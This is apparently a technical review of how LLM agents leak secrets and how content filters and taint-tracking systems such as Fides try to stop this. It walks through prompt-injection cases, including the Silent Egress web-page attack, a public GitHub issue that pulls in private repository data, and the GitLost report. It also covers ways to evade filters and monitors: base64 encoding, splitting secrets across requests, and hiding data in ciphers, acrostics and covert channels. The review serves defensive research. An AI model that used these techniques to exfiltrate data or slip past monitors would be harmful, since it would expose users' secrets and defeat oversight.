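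*CTIGuardian* (2025) tested how well two models sort fragments of threat intelligence (reports on hackers and their methods) into harmful and harmless. GPT-4o mini matched the human labels 93–94% of the time and Mistral-7B 80–88%. This suggests that a model can learn a confidentiality rule for one narrow subject. But a company's secrets cover many subjects, and a sentence about a merger may stop being confidential once the company announces it.

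### Why most alarms are false

Secrets are rare in most traffic, and this lowers precision even for a good filter. Suppose an organisation's agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 carry a secret. A filter with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless calls, that adds 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. In general,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

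where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the share of calls that carry a secret.

Benchmarks often have a much higher *p*. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) used 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. On that mix, the same imaginary filter would catch 1,350 secrets and raise 15 false alarms, for a precision of 99%. The filter would need a false-positive rate below 0.1% to reach even 50% precision on the tool calls.

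In field samples, the share of findings that are genuine is close to the imaginary filter's, or lower. Wang and colleagues ran TruffleHog over a large sample of public repositories and had security specialists check 2,000 of its findings. Fewer than 3.4% were genuine. Rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72% of all findings, and many of these were commit hashes, the harmless identifiers that version-control software assigns to each change. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched real chatbot conversations about code for API keys. Pattern matching flagged 1,380 conversations, a second model that removes placeholders reduced these to 209, and a manual check confirmed 111. That is 8% of the original matches, or slightly more if the second model discarded some real keys.

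Test strings are also a poor guide to the false-positive rate on ordinary data. On Mishra's invented test strings, her scanner raised 17 false alarms, while Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised none. On three open-source projects by other developers, her scanner reported 10 findings, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

At a 1% false-positive rate, an agent that makes 300 calls a day would interrupt its user with about three false alarms a day. According to GitGuardian, developers turn the checks off when false alarms are about that frequent. An operator can raise the threshold instead. If this cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 60%, the filter raises about 160 alarms instead of 1,089, and 60 of them are real, but it misses 40 secrets instead of 10. If the operator keeps the original threshold and only logs the alarms, all 100 secrets get out, and someone has to read 1,089 log entries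 to find the 90 real ones. By then, the keys may already be in use.

### Tests on agent traffic

Nearly all of these figures were measured on documents, repositories or single sentences, but an agent's traffic consists of tool arguments, command output, logs and code, often in fragments. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of risks from coding agents, notes that repository scanners examine stored files, while an agent can leak a secret in output that nobody saves. The review found no benchmark that measures such leaks under realistic development conditions.

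Xia and Park come closest to answering this question. They planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic agent sessions and tested a set of pattern rules that replace each match with a labelled placeholder. The rules missed the 200 credentials (23.5%) that appeared in pieces, because no single piece matched a pattern. Xia and Park's own system, which links related pieces across a session, leaked none. On a separate set of 200 tasks, four models succeeded at least 93% of the time with the original text but 20–39% of the time with placeholders, partly because a placeholder hid the file paths they needed. Xia and Park did not test commercial DLP products or production secret scanners, so their results are weak evidence of how well those tools work.

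Other studies measure what agents expose, but not what a filter would catch. *AgentLeak* (2026) found that agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62–86% of its scenarios, depending on the model, and that even more of it reached the logs. Those scenarios all contain sensitive data, so the figures don't estimate *p* in the formula above. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code, and found security issues in 520. The most common cause was a leftover debugging line that prints a credential. The agent's software then copies that output into the model's context. The study lists redaction at that point as an open problem.

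Such a test needs a way to decide what counts as a leak. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) rejects the easy method of running the filter again on its own output. A detector that missed a password the first time will normally miss it again, so this method drives the measured leakage close to zero by construction.

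## Which leaks do content filters miss?

The accuracy tests used text containing a labelled secret, and better models or more patterns would raise most of the scores. Even a filter with a perfect score would miss other leaks, either because the outgoing message contains nothing the filter could recognise or because the message never passes through the filter.

### Changed form

A filter that searches for patterns can miss a secret that has been encoded. Base64, for example, turns every three bytes into four characters, so an API key loses the prefix that its pattern requires, and a card number is no longer a row of digits with a checksum. The recipient can decode either one instantly. Encoding also happens without an attacker, since mail software routinely encodes attachments in base64. A filter can decode common encodings before it searches, but Google's Model Armor doesn't do so for base64,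 hexadecimal or URL encoding. An attacker whose text is steering the agent can also ask for an encoding that the filter doesn't try.

An API key is useless unless every character arrives, so any disguise for it has to be reversible. An email about layoffs is easier to disguise. A mail assistant can summarize it in two sentences or translate it into Portuguese, and the recipient still learns who is about to lose their job. A name detector may flag the people mentioned, but it can't detect that the message is about layoffs.

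*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) compared several text detectors on attempts to extract credentials from a small open-weight model. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Searching for the exact secret scored 0.73, approximate matching 0.80, and comparing meanings 0.90, with false-positive rates of 8–11%. Detectors did worse against the heavier disguises in *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that hid data with ciphers, acrostics and rewordings. A detector that looked for improbable text scored 0.518, barely better than chance. A classifier trained on some of the disguises scored 0.295 on kinds it had not seen, so it tended to rate the hidden secrets as less suspicious than ordinary text. None of these detectors was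 a commercial DLP product, and the two papers share authors, so they are not independent evidence.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) explains that a message can carry data in features such as its formatting or timing, even when it has ordinary wording, no recognisable secret and an approved recipient.

### Secrets with no pattern

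The layoffs email is hard to catch even when the assistant forwards it word for word. Microsoft lets administrators add confidential terms and project names to the list its Copilot filter checks for, but someone has to think of each term in advance. A rule for a project's code name won't flag a message about "the company we're buying in March".

Whether a date or number is sensitive can depend on the sentence around it. PayPal's gateway for language-model traffic therefore combines pattern rules with a detection model that reads the surrounding text (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*).

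A general-purpose language model can go further and apply a written policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), by researchers at Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, tests this on prompts to coding agents, with a plain-text policy that non-engineers can edit. On a test set of 927 prompts, the filter blocked 96.5% of those it should have blocked and 3.0% of harmless ones. Refining the policy took about 15 minutes and ten added lines. This is good evidence that a filter can recognise business data with no fixed format, at least in prompts that people type.

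Because secrets are rare, most of the filter's alarms would still be false. If one message in 1,000 contained a secret, about 97% of the alarms would be false. The policy also has to describe the secret. For example, a policy specific enough to catch leaks about the layoffs reveals them to everyone who can read it.

### Facts inferred from harmless pieces

Sometimes no message contains the secret in any form. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold a table that reveals little by itself. In their main example, one table links customer numbers to names, another lists purchases, and a third covers insurance claims. Someone who queries all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit. They can then infer that he may be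 checking himself for heart trouble, which is not recorded in any of the tables.

A content filter checking any one of these answers would find a name, a customer number or a product, and blocking all of those would stop the agents from doing ordinary customer service. Patil and colleagues instead used language models to judge each question, which should be easier than catching the leak with a pattern filter. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked only 31–39% of the sensitive questions. When the agents also considered what the questioner might do with each answer, they blocked 89–97%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 64–76% to 53–62%. The attacker in these tests started with a correct plan of what to ask, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

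*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats the problem mathematically. Suppose agent *i* knows a secret *Sᵢ* and produces an output *Oᵢ*. A natural privacy rule is

I(*Oᵢ*; *Sᵢ*) ≤ *εᵢ*

where I is mutual information, the amount that the output tells an observer about the secret, and *εᵢ* is the most that this agent may reveal. The paper's analysis shows that every agent can stay within its limit while the system as a whole leaks significantly more, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced. Checking each output separately therefore doesn't limit the total, however good the check is.

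### Fragments spread over several requests

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by splitting up a secret that a filter would otherwise recognise. If an agent sends a card number as two groups of eight digits in separate requests, neither group matches the pattern for a card, so the filter never runs the checksum. Splitting can also happen by accident, for example when an agent reads a long file in chunks and a key spans two of them. In Xia and Park's synthetic agent sessions, pattern rules missed all 200 credentials that appeared in pieces.

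*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes, but does not test, a possible attack in which several innocuous-looking writes each pass a content check. Chauhan and Revankar tested something similar in 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks.

- Searching each reply for the exact secret detected none of the conversations.
- LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that judged each turn alone, detected 12% and wrongly blocked 4% of harmless cases.
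- Planted fake credentials detected 6%.
- A score that accumulated over the whole conversation detected 90%.

Most conversations that escaped the cumulative score leaked early and ended before the total reached the threshold. Chauhan and Revankar call these results preliminary, because they built the small test set themselves. But the gap between 12% and 90% is large, and it is plausible because a detector that judges each turn alone cannot add up small leaks.

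### Images

Many agents operate a phone or computer using screenshots, which they often send to a model run by another company. A text filter can't read a screenshot unless other software extracts the text first. Microsoft says its DLP can scan images in email for sensitive information, though its document fingerprinting skips image-only files.

Even when a filter can read the text in a screenshot, it can miss private facts that the rest of the screen reveals. In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted private facts in phone apps and ran an agent on 28 tasks that did not need them. A judge model then checked which of those facts it could infer from the screenshots. Leakage was scored from 0 to 1, with health and financial facts counting for more than facts such as shopping preferences. Replacing names and other identifying text with placeholders reduced the score only from 0.766 to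 0.752, because the screenshots still showed photos, health panels and shopping recommendations. One shopping app recommended baby products to a user who wanted sunglasses, which suggested a pregnancy.

Shen and colleagues' own system hides whatever the task doesn't need, including pictures, and reduced the score to 0.268. But the agent completed fewer ordinary phone tasks with the system on, 64 out of a separate set of 116, compared with 77 without it. The benefit was much smaller on the nine tasks that used Gmail, Drive and Photos, where text replacement scored 0.402 and the full system 0.347.

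Vision models can check screenshots for private content without text extraction, but *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found them unreliable. It tested eight models on screenshots from real agent sessions. On average, the models correctly judged whether an Android screenshot contained anything private 89.0% of the time, but found only 52.9% of the individual private items. On PC screenshots, which are more crowded, they found 13.5%. An item counted as found only if the model got both its text and its position roughly right. A filter needs the position to mask individual items, but not to block every screenshot with private content.

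### Routes the filter does not inspect

Even a filter that recognises every secret will miss those in text it never receives, such as the tool-call arguments that Bedrock's filter skips. Chauhan and Revankar's prototype has the same gap, which they call a "severe structural blind spot" because agents mostly use credentials in tool calls.

Microsoft lets administrators stop Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains a card number or another type of sensitive information. According to Microsoft, the rule checks the text the user types into the prompt. If the user types a harmless question and Copilot builds its web search from a confidential email it has retrieved, nothing in the documented rule would stop the search.

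PayPal's gateway shows how such gaps arise in a large company. The gateway handles traffic to language models, while a separate platform governs which tools an agent may use. Sasidharan and colleagues list tool calls as work in progress for the gateway. PayPal turns on content filtering only for the uses it has decided require it. Voice calls take a separate path, where the gateway forwards audio without buffering it.

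### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often an agent leaks data by a route its user can't see. They ran an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, and put a secret in its context. The user asked it to summarise a web page every time. The agent's software automatically fetched the page and added its title, description, body and link text to the context. One of these contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address, where a server logged whatever arrived.

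The experiment tested four places for the instruction, two ways of reaching the page (directly or through redirects), and two ways of sending the secret (whole or in four pieces). It ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. In 423 of them (88.1%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. Redirects made almost no difference. In 120 control runs on harmless pages, the agent sent no requests to the attacker's server.

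In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer was a normal summary with no sign of the leak, so a filter that checked only that answer would have missed it. This is the study's most useful result for deciding where to put a filter, and it doesn't depend much on the exact success rate.

The 88.1% success rate is neither a lower nor an upper bound for current assistants. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because the injected text was simple, but they also say the set-up favoured the attacker, with a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view. They tested only one small model. They suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, whereas OpenAI reports that its models refuse most attempts to extract secrets.

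Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. A request reached the attacker in 238 of 240 runs when the agent had to send the secret whole, but in only 185 of 240 when it had to send it in four pieces. The drop makes sense for a small model, which has to keep track of the pieces over several tool calls.

It is unclear how often the attacker could have put the pieces back together. The 185 runs include any in which a single request arrived, whatever it carried. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but never report it. They do report a measure called Leak@k, the share of runs in which any piece of sensitive data appears in the first *k* requests:

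| How the agent sent the secret | Leak@1 | Leak@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| In pieces | 26.3% | 15.8% |

The second row is impossible under that definition. A run with sensitive data in its first request also has sensitive data in its first three, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the software measured something else. Leak@1 is also far below the 77% of split runs that reached the server, perhaps because the software didn't recognise short fragments as sensitive, or because many of those requests carried no part of the secret. The paper's headline claim that splitting reduces single-request leakage by 73% deserves little weight because it rests on this measure.

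### What the defence tests show

Lan and colleagues then tried several defences, with 30 runs each. In every run, the instruction was in the body of the page, there was no redirect, and the secret was not split.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Attempts blocked | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| System prompt that forbids following web content | 20 | 0 | 20 |
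| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Both of these | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | none to block | 0 |

Even with both prompt-hardening measures, more than half of the attacks on this model worked. The allowlist blocked all 30 attempts because it permitted only four domains and the attacker's wasn't one of them. That result is weak evidence about how well an allowlist would stop an attacker who can route data through a permitted site.

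The two content filters also have zeros, but the evidence behind them is much weaker. The entropy filter blocked nothing because the agent never tried to send anything while the filter was on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when monitored this way. But the filter checks a request after the model has written it, and nothing in the filter's description indicates that the model would know it exists. The fall from 30 attempts to none is too large to be chance, so the runs must have differed in some other way, or the count of attempts is wrong. Either way, the result doesn't show whether the filter works.

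The paper's filter would let the paper's own sample key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, through whole. The filter flags values longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4.0 bits per character. The sample key has 20 characters, but the *E* and the underscore appear three times each and the other 14 once, so its entropy is only about 3.85. A real, randomly generated key of the same length would often have higher entropy.

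The keyword filter blocked only seven attempts, and a filter that missed one attempt in five would still block seven in a row about 21% of the time. The filter also looks for words such as "secret" and "api_key", and the sample key contains both. Most real keys don't contain such words, so if the runs used a key like the sample, the test was unusually easy. Lan and colleagues attribute the low number of detections to the model sometimes encoding or reformatting the secret. If it had, some of those requests should have got past the filter and reached the server, but none did.

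None of the defence tests used a split secret, so the claim that splitting gets past simple DLP is an inference, though a strong one for these two filters. The entropy filter ignores values of 10 characters or fewer, so it would skip a four-character piece. Lan and colleagues list four such pieces of the sample key, and none contains a word on the keyword filter's list. The four pieces omit the key's last four characters, so the attacker in this example wouldn't get the whole key. A filter that joined successive requests to the same destination might still catch the pieces, but the tests didn't include one.

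### What filters still catch

Most of these misses require someone to disguise the data or send it by an unusual route. An employee who pastes a customer's card number into a prompt does neither, nor does an agent that copies a key from a log into a bug report. Sasidharan and colleagues therefore claim only that PayPal's filter "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing that no sensitive value is ever sent". They also rely on data classification and contracts with model providers. If the filter can't complete a check, the gateway doesn't send the request. They don't report how many leaks the filter has caught.

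A basic filter can run quickly. In Chauhan and Revankar's tests on single-turn attacks, searching the output for planted fake credentials took 2 milliseconds and detected 30% of attacks with no false positives. A broader output filter took 50 milliseconds and detected 55%, with a false-positive rate of 8%. PayPal reports 4 milliseconds for its gateway, but that benchmark covers only the core handling of requests, not the filter.

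Evading a filter may make an attack less likely to succeed. In the *Silent Egress* runs, splitting the secret cut the share of runs in which any of it reached the attacker from 99% to 77%, so the whole secret arrived in at most 77% of the split runs. A filter that forces attackers to split secrets would therefore have stopped some attacks on that small model, even if it detected none of the fragments. This benefit will probably shrink as models get better at following instructions with several steps.

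## How does taint tracking label data and check tool calls?

A taint tracker relies on the label each piece of data received on arrival and on a rule for combining labels when an agent combines data. It does not inspect the wording of a message, so translating the layoffs email into Portuguese or encoding an API key in base64 does not affect its checks.

### Labels and joins

In the simplest scheme, each piece of data has a confidentiality label, either public or private, and an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted. A customer's complaint in the user's inbox would be private and untrusted, and a page on the company's public website would be public and trusted.

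A more precise confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a summary based on both, because A has no right to the second document and D has no right to the first:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

This operation, called a join, gives derived data the combined restrictions of its inputs, like the ⊕ in Denning's model. An integrity label can also be a list of everyone who could have written part of the data, in which case the join takes the union of the lists. If A, B and C can edit one document and B, C and D can edit another, any of the four may have influenced a summary of both. With two-valued labels, one private input makes the result private, and one untrusted input makes it untrusted.

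New data can remove readers from a label or add possible writers, but never the reverse. An agent's context therefore becomes more restricted as the agent works, unless someone deliberately relaxes the label.

### The tracked loop

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built these labels into a system called Fides. It runs the ordinary agent loop with some bookkeeping added:

1. The software labels the system message and the user's request, by default as trusted and public. Their join is the first label of the context.
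2. When a tool returns data, the software joins the data's label to the context label.
3. The model receives the context and produces text, which gets the context label.
4. If the text is a request for a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument inherit that label.
5. Ordinary code compares the labels with the policy for that tool. If the call breaks the policy, the tool doesn't run.
6. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the joined labels of the request, its arguments and any data the tool read. The loop then returns to step 2.

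Anything the tool writes gets the same label as its result. If the mail assistant saves notes on a private email to a file and opens the file a week later, the notes are still labeled private, as long as the system kept the label with the file.

Giving the context label to everything the model produces is cautious. If the assistant reads a private email and then writes "Happy birthday", the greeting is labeled private too.

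In the formal description of Fides, a failed check ends the run. In tests, Fides instead blocked the call and notified the model, which could then try another way to finish the task.

### Two policies

The consequential-action policy lets tools with real effects, such as paying a bill or deleting a file, run only if the request and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy lets a tool send a piece of text only if everyone who will receive it is on the text's list of readers. This includes every recipient of an email and every participant in a group chat.

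By itself, the confidentiality policy limits where data can go, but it doesn't stop prompt injection. A stranger's email could still make the mail assistant delete messages, or send the manager a false summary of emails that the manager is allowed to read.

With only the consequential-action policy, untrusted text can't trigger a leak, but the model can still cause one by mistake. Costa and colleagues argue that when private data leaves from a trusted context, we can assume the release was intentional. That assumption seems too strong, because they acknowledge elsewhere that models misinterpret users' intentions even when all the data is trusted, and the agents in *AgentCIScope* leaked private information on tasks with no attacker. Enforcing both policies guards against both untrusted text and the model's mistakes, but also blocks more harmless work.

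Because ordinary code does the checking, an injection can't get past it by being more persuasive. Costa and colleagues prove that the loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. This means that if two runs start with the same public data but different secrets, and the agent takes the same path in both, its actions have the same effect on public data. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of path (Denning's implicit flow), from timing, or from the length of network packets. A stricter property would also cover the choice of path, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because, once the agent had read anything private, it would in effect forbid every tool that might write something public.

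### A public issue and a private repository

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes how to build these checks into real products, works through two cases. One is based on an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub. In it, a user, Alex, has access to a company's private repository. An attacker opens an issue in a public repository, asking for information from the private one to be posted as a comment. Alex then asks an agent, which has Alex's permissions, to handle the issue.

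The context starts as trusted and public. When the agent reads the issue, the context becomes untrusted, because anyone can open an issue in a public repository. If the agent follows the attacker's request and reads the private repository, the context becomes untrusted and private. When the agent then tries to post the comment, the policy blocks the call.

The rule Microsoft describes for this case is looser than either of Fides's two policies because it blocks a public post only if the context is both untrusted and private. The table shows whether each rule would let an agent post a public comment.

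| Context | Consequential-action policy | Confidentiality policy | Microsoft's rule for GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Untrusted, public | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Trusted, private | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Untrusted, private | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

Microsoft's looser rule is practical because it lets an agent that has read a public issue reply without approval, as long as it hasn't read anything private. The consequential-action policy would always require approval for that reply. But Microsoft's rule also lets an agent publish private data from a trusted context, so it wouldn't prevent a leak caused by the model's own mistake.

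### Priya's sales figures

Microsoft's other case is a leak of that kind. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. To be helpful, the agent might include the figures in its reply to Marco.

Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

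{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't on the list, so the agent can't send him the reply without Alex's approval. A content filter would have trouble catching this, because sales figures have no fixed format and Marco works for the same company. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

The reply gets the same label whether or not it mentions the figures, so the agent would also need approval to tell Marco that Alex is free for lunch. It would even need approval to answer Priya, since she isn't entitled to read Marco's email. An agent could avoid this by handling each email in a separate context.

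Microsoft's looser rule might not catch this leak. If the company labels its employees' emails as trusted, the context is trusted and private, and the rule allows the message. Microsoft's sample policy for posting in Teams, its workplace chat service, is similar. It allows any message written in a trusted context. In an untrusted context, it checks whether every member of the channel may read the text. If not, it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access. A mail tool with the same policy would send Marco the figures if the emails counted as trusted. A developer who wants protection from both attackers and mistakes therefore has to apply the confidentiality policy in trusted contexts too.

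### Who assigns the first labels

The system joins labels automatically, but someone has to choose each source's initial label, usually the developer of the tool that fetches the data or an administrator who connects the tool to the agent.

Some labels can be taken directly from the data. When Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, they treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Integrity was harder to label, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. For instance, if an attack used the body of any email, they treated every email body as untrusted. This gives a clear baseline for a test, but a company can't copy the method because it doesn't know where future attacks will appear. Costa and colleagues mention more realistic evidence, such as timestamps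 that outsiders can't alter and mail servers' checks on the sender's address.

Fides labels the system message and the user's request as public unless a developer chooses otherwise. With this default, if the mail assistant's system message contained its API key, the confidentiality policy would let the assistant send the key to anyone.

GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) labels data mainly by whether its repository is public. The labelling code's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), explains that files in a public repository are untrusted because anyone can propose changes to them, while files in a private repository are trusted because only collaborators can change them. If a search covers several repositories, the server labels the result private if any matching repository is private.

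GitHub and Microsoft label issues in private repositories differently. GitHub treats all issues as untrusted because an attacker could control their contents, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, while Microsoft describes private files and issues as trusted. The difference could determine whether an agent posts something publicly, because under the looser rule a private context blocks a public post only if it is also untrusted. GitHub's documentation covers version 1.0.5, from May 2026, and a later version of the server no longer contains this package, so the rules may have changed.

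GitHub uses a finer scale in Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents on repository chores such as sorting new issues. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a component called a guard, which labels each item by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Code merged into the main branch ranks highest, followed by content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors, and then from strangers. Maintainers can raise an item's rank with a tag or, if they enable the option, a thumbs-up. The code that compares labels doesn't depend on their meaning, so a developer could add a guard for another service, such as Slack, without changing that code.

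These ranks depend on maintainers' judgement and on the security of their accounts. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the guard will still rank the attacker's comments as approved.

### Labels and policies in MCP

An agent may use tools from many suppliers, so the client, which is the software running the agent, needs a common way to receive labels. Microsoft puts these labels in MCP's metadata fields. A server attaches labels to the data it returns, and the client joins them to the context label and attaches the result to the next tool call. One call can have several labels. In Microsoft's example of a Teams message, the request as a whole is untrusted and public, while the message text is trusted and has two permitted readers.

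Older clients ignore the extra metadata and keep working, so labels are easy to introduce, but they protect nothing until the client enforces them. GitHub's server includes labels only if configured to, and according to pkg.go.dev, the enforcement code is in a separate service.

A server can also supply a policy for each tool. Microsoft's prototype writes policies in Rego, a language for access rules, and each policy returns one of three decisions: allow, deny or ask a person. Microsoft extended Rego so that a policy can look up current information before deciding. The Teams policy, for example, fetches the list of channel members when the agent tries to post. GitHub's labels only mark data as private, so when the data is about to leave, the client also has to look up who can read the repository.

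Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that adds labels for servers that lack them. For each tool, someone has to write a description of its output, a function that computes the output's label, and a policy, unless a built-in one will do. This would be a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools.

Microsoft suggests an option that takes less work, based on the hints MCP tools can already carry. A tool that only reads from a closed system can always run. A tool that reads from the open web can run only if all its arguments are public, since a web address can carry data out. A destructive tool may always need the user's approval. The gateway can also assume that results from the open web are untrusted and that results from any tool requiring a login are private. These rules need no code for individual tools, but they would label all results from tools requiring a login as private,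 including pages that anyone can read.

### Current implementations

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for these checks, which are off unless the user sets the FIDES_IFC flag. When the flag is set, the agent keeps a context label and applies built-in policies to selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. According to Microsoft, this support doesn't yet cover all tools or other MCP servers, so it doesn't protect a mailbox the user also connects.

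Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has included a Fides module since version 1.3.0. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May. As of June 2026, the module was still experimental and available only in Python, with a .NET version planned. The module has three confidentiality levels: public, private, and a higher level for credentials and personal data. A developer can label each item a tool returns, or declare one integrity label for all the tool's output. For tools that write or send data, the developer can refuse calls from an untrusted context or set the highest confidentiality level the tool accepts.

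When a call breaks a policy, the module can block it, ask the user, or only log it. Microsoft recommends the logging mode for developers adding the module to an existing agent, so they can see what it would have blocked.

Microsoft's two descriptions of the module differ on how it labels output from a tool that the developer forgot to label. The May announcement says trusted and public. The later documentation says untrusted and public, and describes this default as one that "fails closed rather than open". That is true for integrity, because the module treats the output as untrusted, but not for confidentiality. If a developer connects a payroll database and forgets the label, the module will treat salaries as public, and the confidentiality policy won't stop the agent from posting them.

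**SAMOS** attaches labels to tools instead of data. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) argues that labelling individual pieces of data is hard at scale. In SAMOS, a developer or administrator marks each tool's sources and destinations as high or low confidentiality. All tool calls pass through a gateway, which keeps a confidentiality level for the whole session. The labels can also list the network addresses, files and programs a tool needs, so that a policy can restrict the rest.

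Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the same kind of GitHub attack. The agent lists the issues in a public repository, which sets the session to low. The malicious issue then leads the agent to request a file from a private repository, and the gateway blocks the request. Microsoft's design lets the agent read the private file but blocks the public comment. SAMOS keeps the private data away from the model, but it would also stop a developer who legitimately wants to compare a public bug report with private code.

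Labelling tools is also difficult in this case because GitHub's file-reading tool works on both public and private repositories, so neither "high" nor "low" is always right. Ntousakis proposes either splitting it into two tools or having it return the confidentiality of each file, which brings back labels on data. The thesis presents only this case study and no benchmark results, and Ntousakis acknowledges that manual labels with only two levels may be too coarse for complex uses.

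In **GitHub Agentic Workflows**, a gateway removes any item whose integrity label ranks below a set minimum before the item reaches the model. According to GitHub, agents in public repositories see only approved or merged content by default, while private repositories have no default minimum. Teams that use an agent to sort issues from the public have to lower the minimum, since the default would hide most of those issues.

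The system also labels data from private repositories, but it did not yet use those labels to block anything when GitHub Next described it. GitHub Next states that integrity filtering therefore cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another. *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (SiliconANGLE, July 2026) reported that Noma Security researchers had found such a leak in Agentic Workflows. An attacker with no access to the private repositories could extract their data by posting one crafted issue in a public repository.

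## How do designs stop labels from blocking everything?

Any token a language model reads may affect any token it writes, so a cautious taint tracker gives everything an agent writes the combined labels of everything in its context. This leads to label creep, or label explosion, in which one stranger's email or one confidential file restricts all the agent's later actions, including unrelated ones.

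Suppose the mail assistant's user asks it to summarise the week's messages about a project and send the summary to a manager. One message comes from a customer, so the context becomes untrusted, and the consequential-action policy blocks the email to the manager. Another message mentions layoffs and has only two permitted readers, so the confidentiality policy stops the assistant from sending anything it writes to anyone else. If the user later asks the assistant in the same conversation to accept a lunch invitation, the tracker blocks that too. In tests by Costa and colleagues, such policy checks roughly halved the number of office tasks a basic agent completed.

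Label creep also affects the programs an agent runs. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, keeps one label for the shell and every program running in it. It gives each network endpoint a single label, so it can't treat two pages on the same server differently.

### Hiding data in variables

Fides, a system built by Costa and colleagues, limits label creep by keeping restricted data out of the context. When any part of a tool's result has a stricter label than the context, Fides stores that part in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see when an email arrived but only placeholders for its subject and body.

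The model can use hidden text without reading it. To send the project summary, it would:

1. search the inbox, which returns variables;
2. ask a quarantined model, which can read untrusted text but has no tools, to summarise them into another variable;
3. call the mail tool with the manager's address and the name of that variable.

Fides then substitutes the real text, with its labels, and checks the policy before the tool runs. The division of labour comes from Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, which hides all tool results. Fides hides only those that would make the context's label more restrictive.

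The customer's email never reaches the model that chooses the tool and the recipient, so it can't redirect the summary. But hiding data unblocks only the actions that don't use it. The summary keeps the labels of the emails it came from, so a policy that requires every argument to be trusted would still block sending it. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. Under that policy, an injected instruction could still make the quarantined model write an empty or false summary, which the manager would receive. The manager must also be allowed to read every email behind the summary.

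Some tasks require the planning model to get information from the hidden text. If the user says "add any meeting requests to my calendar", the model's next step depends on whether the text contains any. Fides lets the planning model query the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, and the software prevents any other kind of answer. Free text has no fixed limit on how much information it can carry, but a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or about 1.6 bits for three options.

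Fides adds an answer's type to its label, so a policy can let an untrusted yes or no influence a calendar entry while refusing untrusted free text. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the meeting's details into a variable for the calendar tool. A stranger could use this to add a fake meeting, but couldn't make the assistant forward the inbox. This design makes a small exception to the tracker's guarantee, and many small answers can together leak a lot of information.

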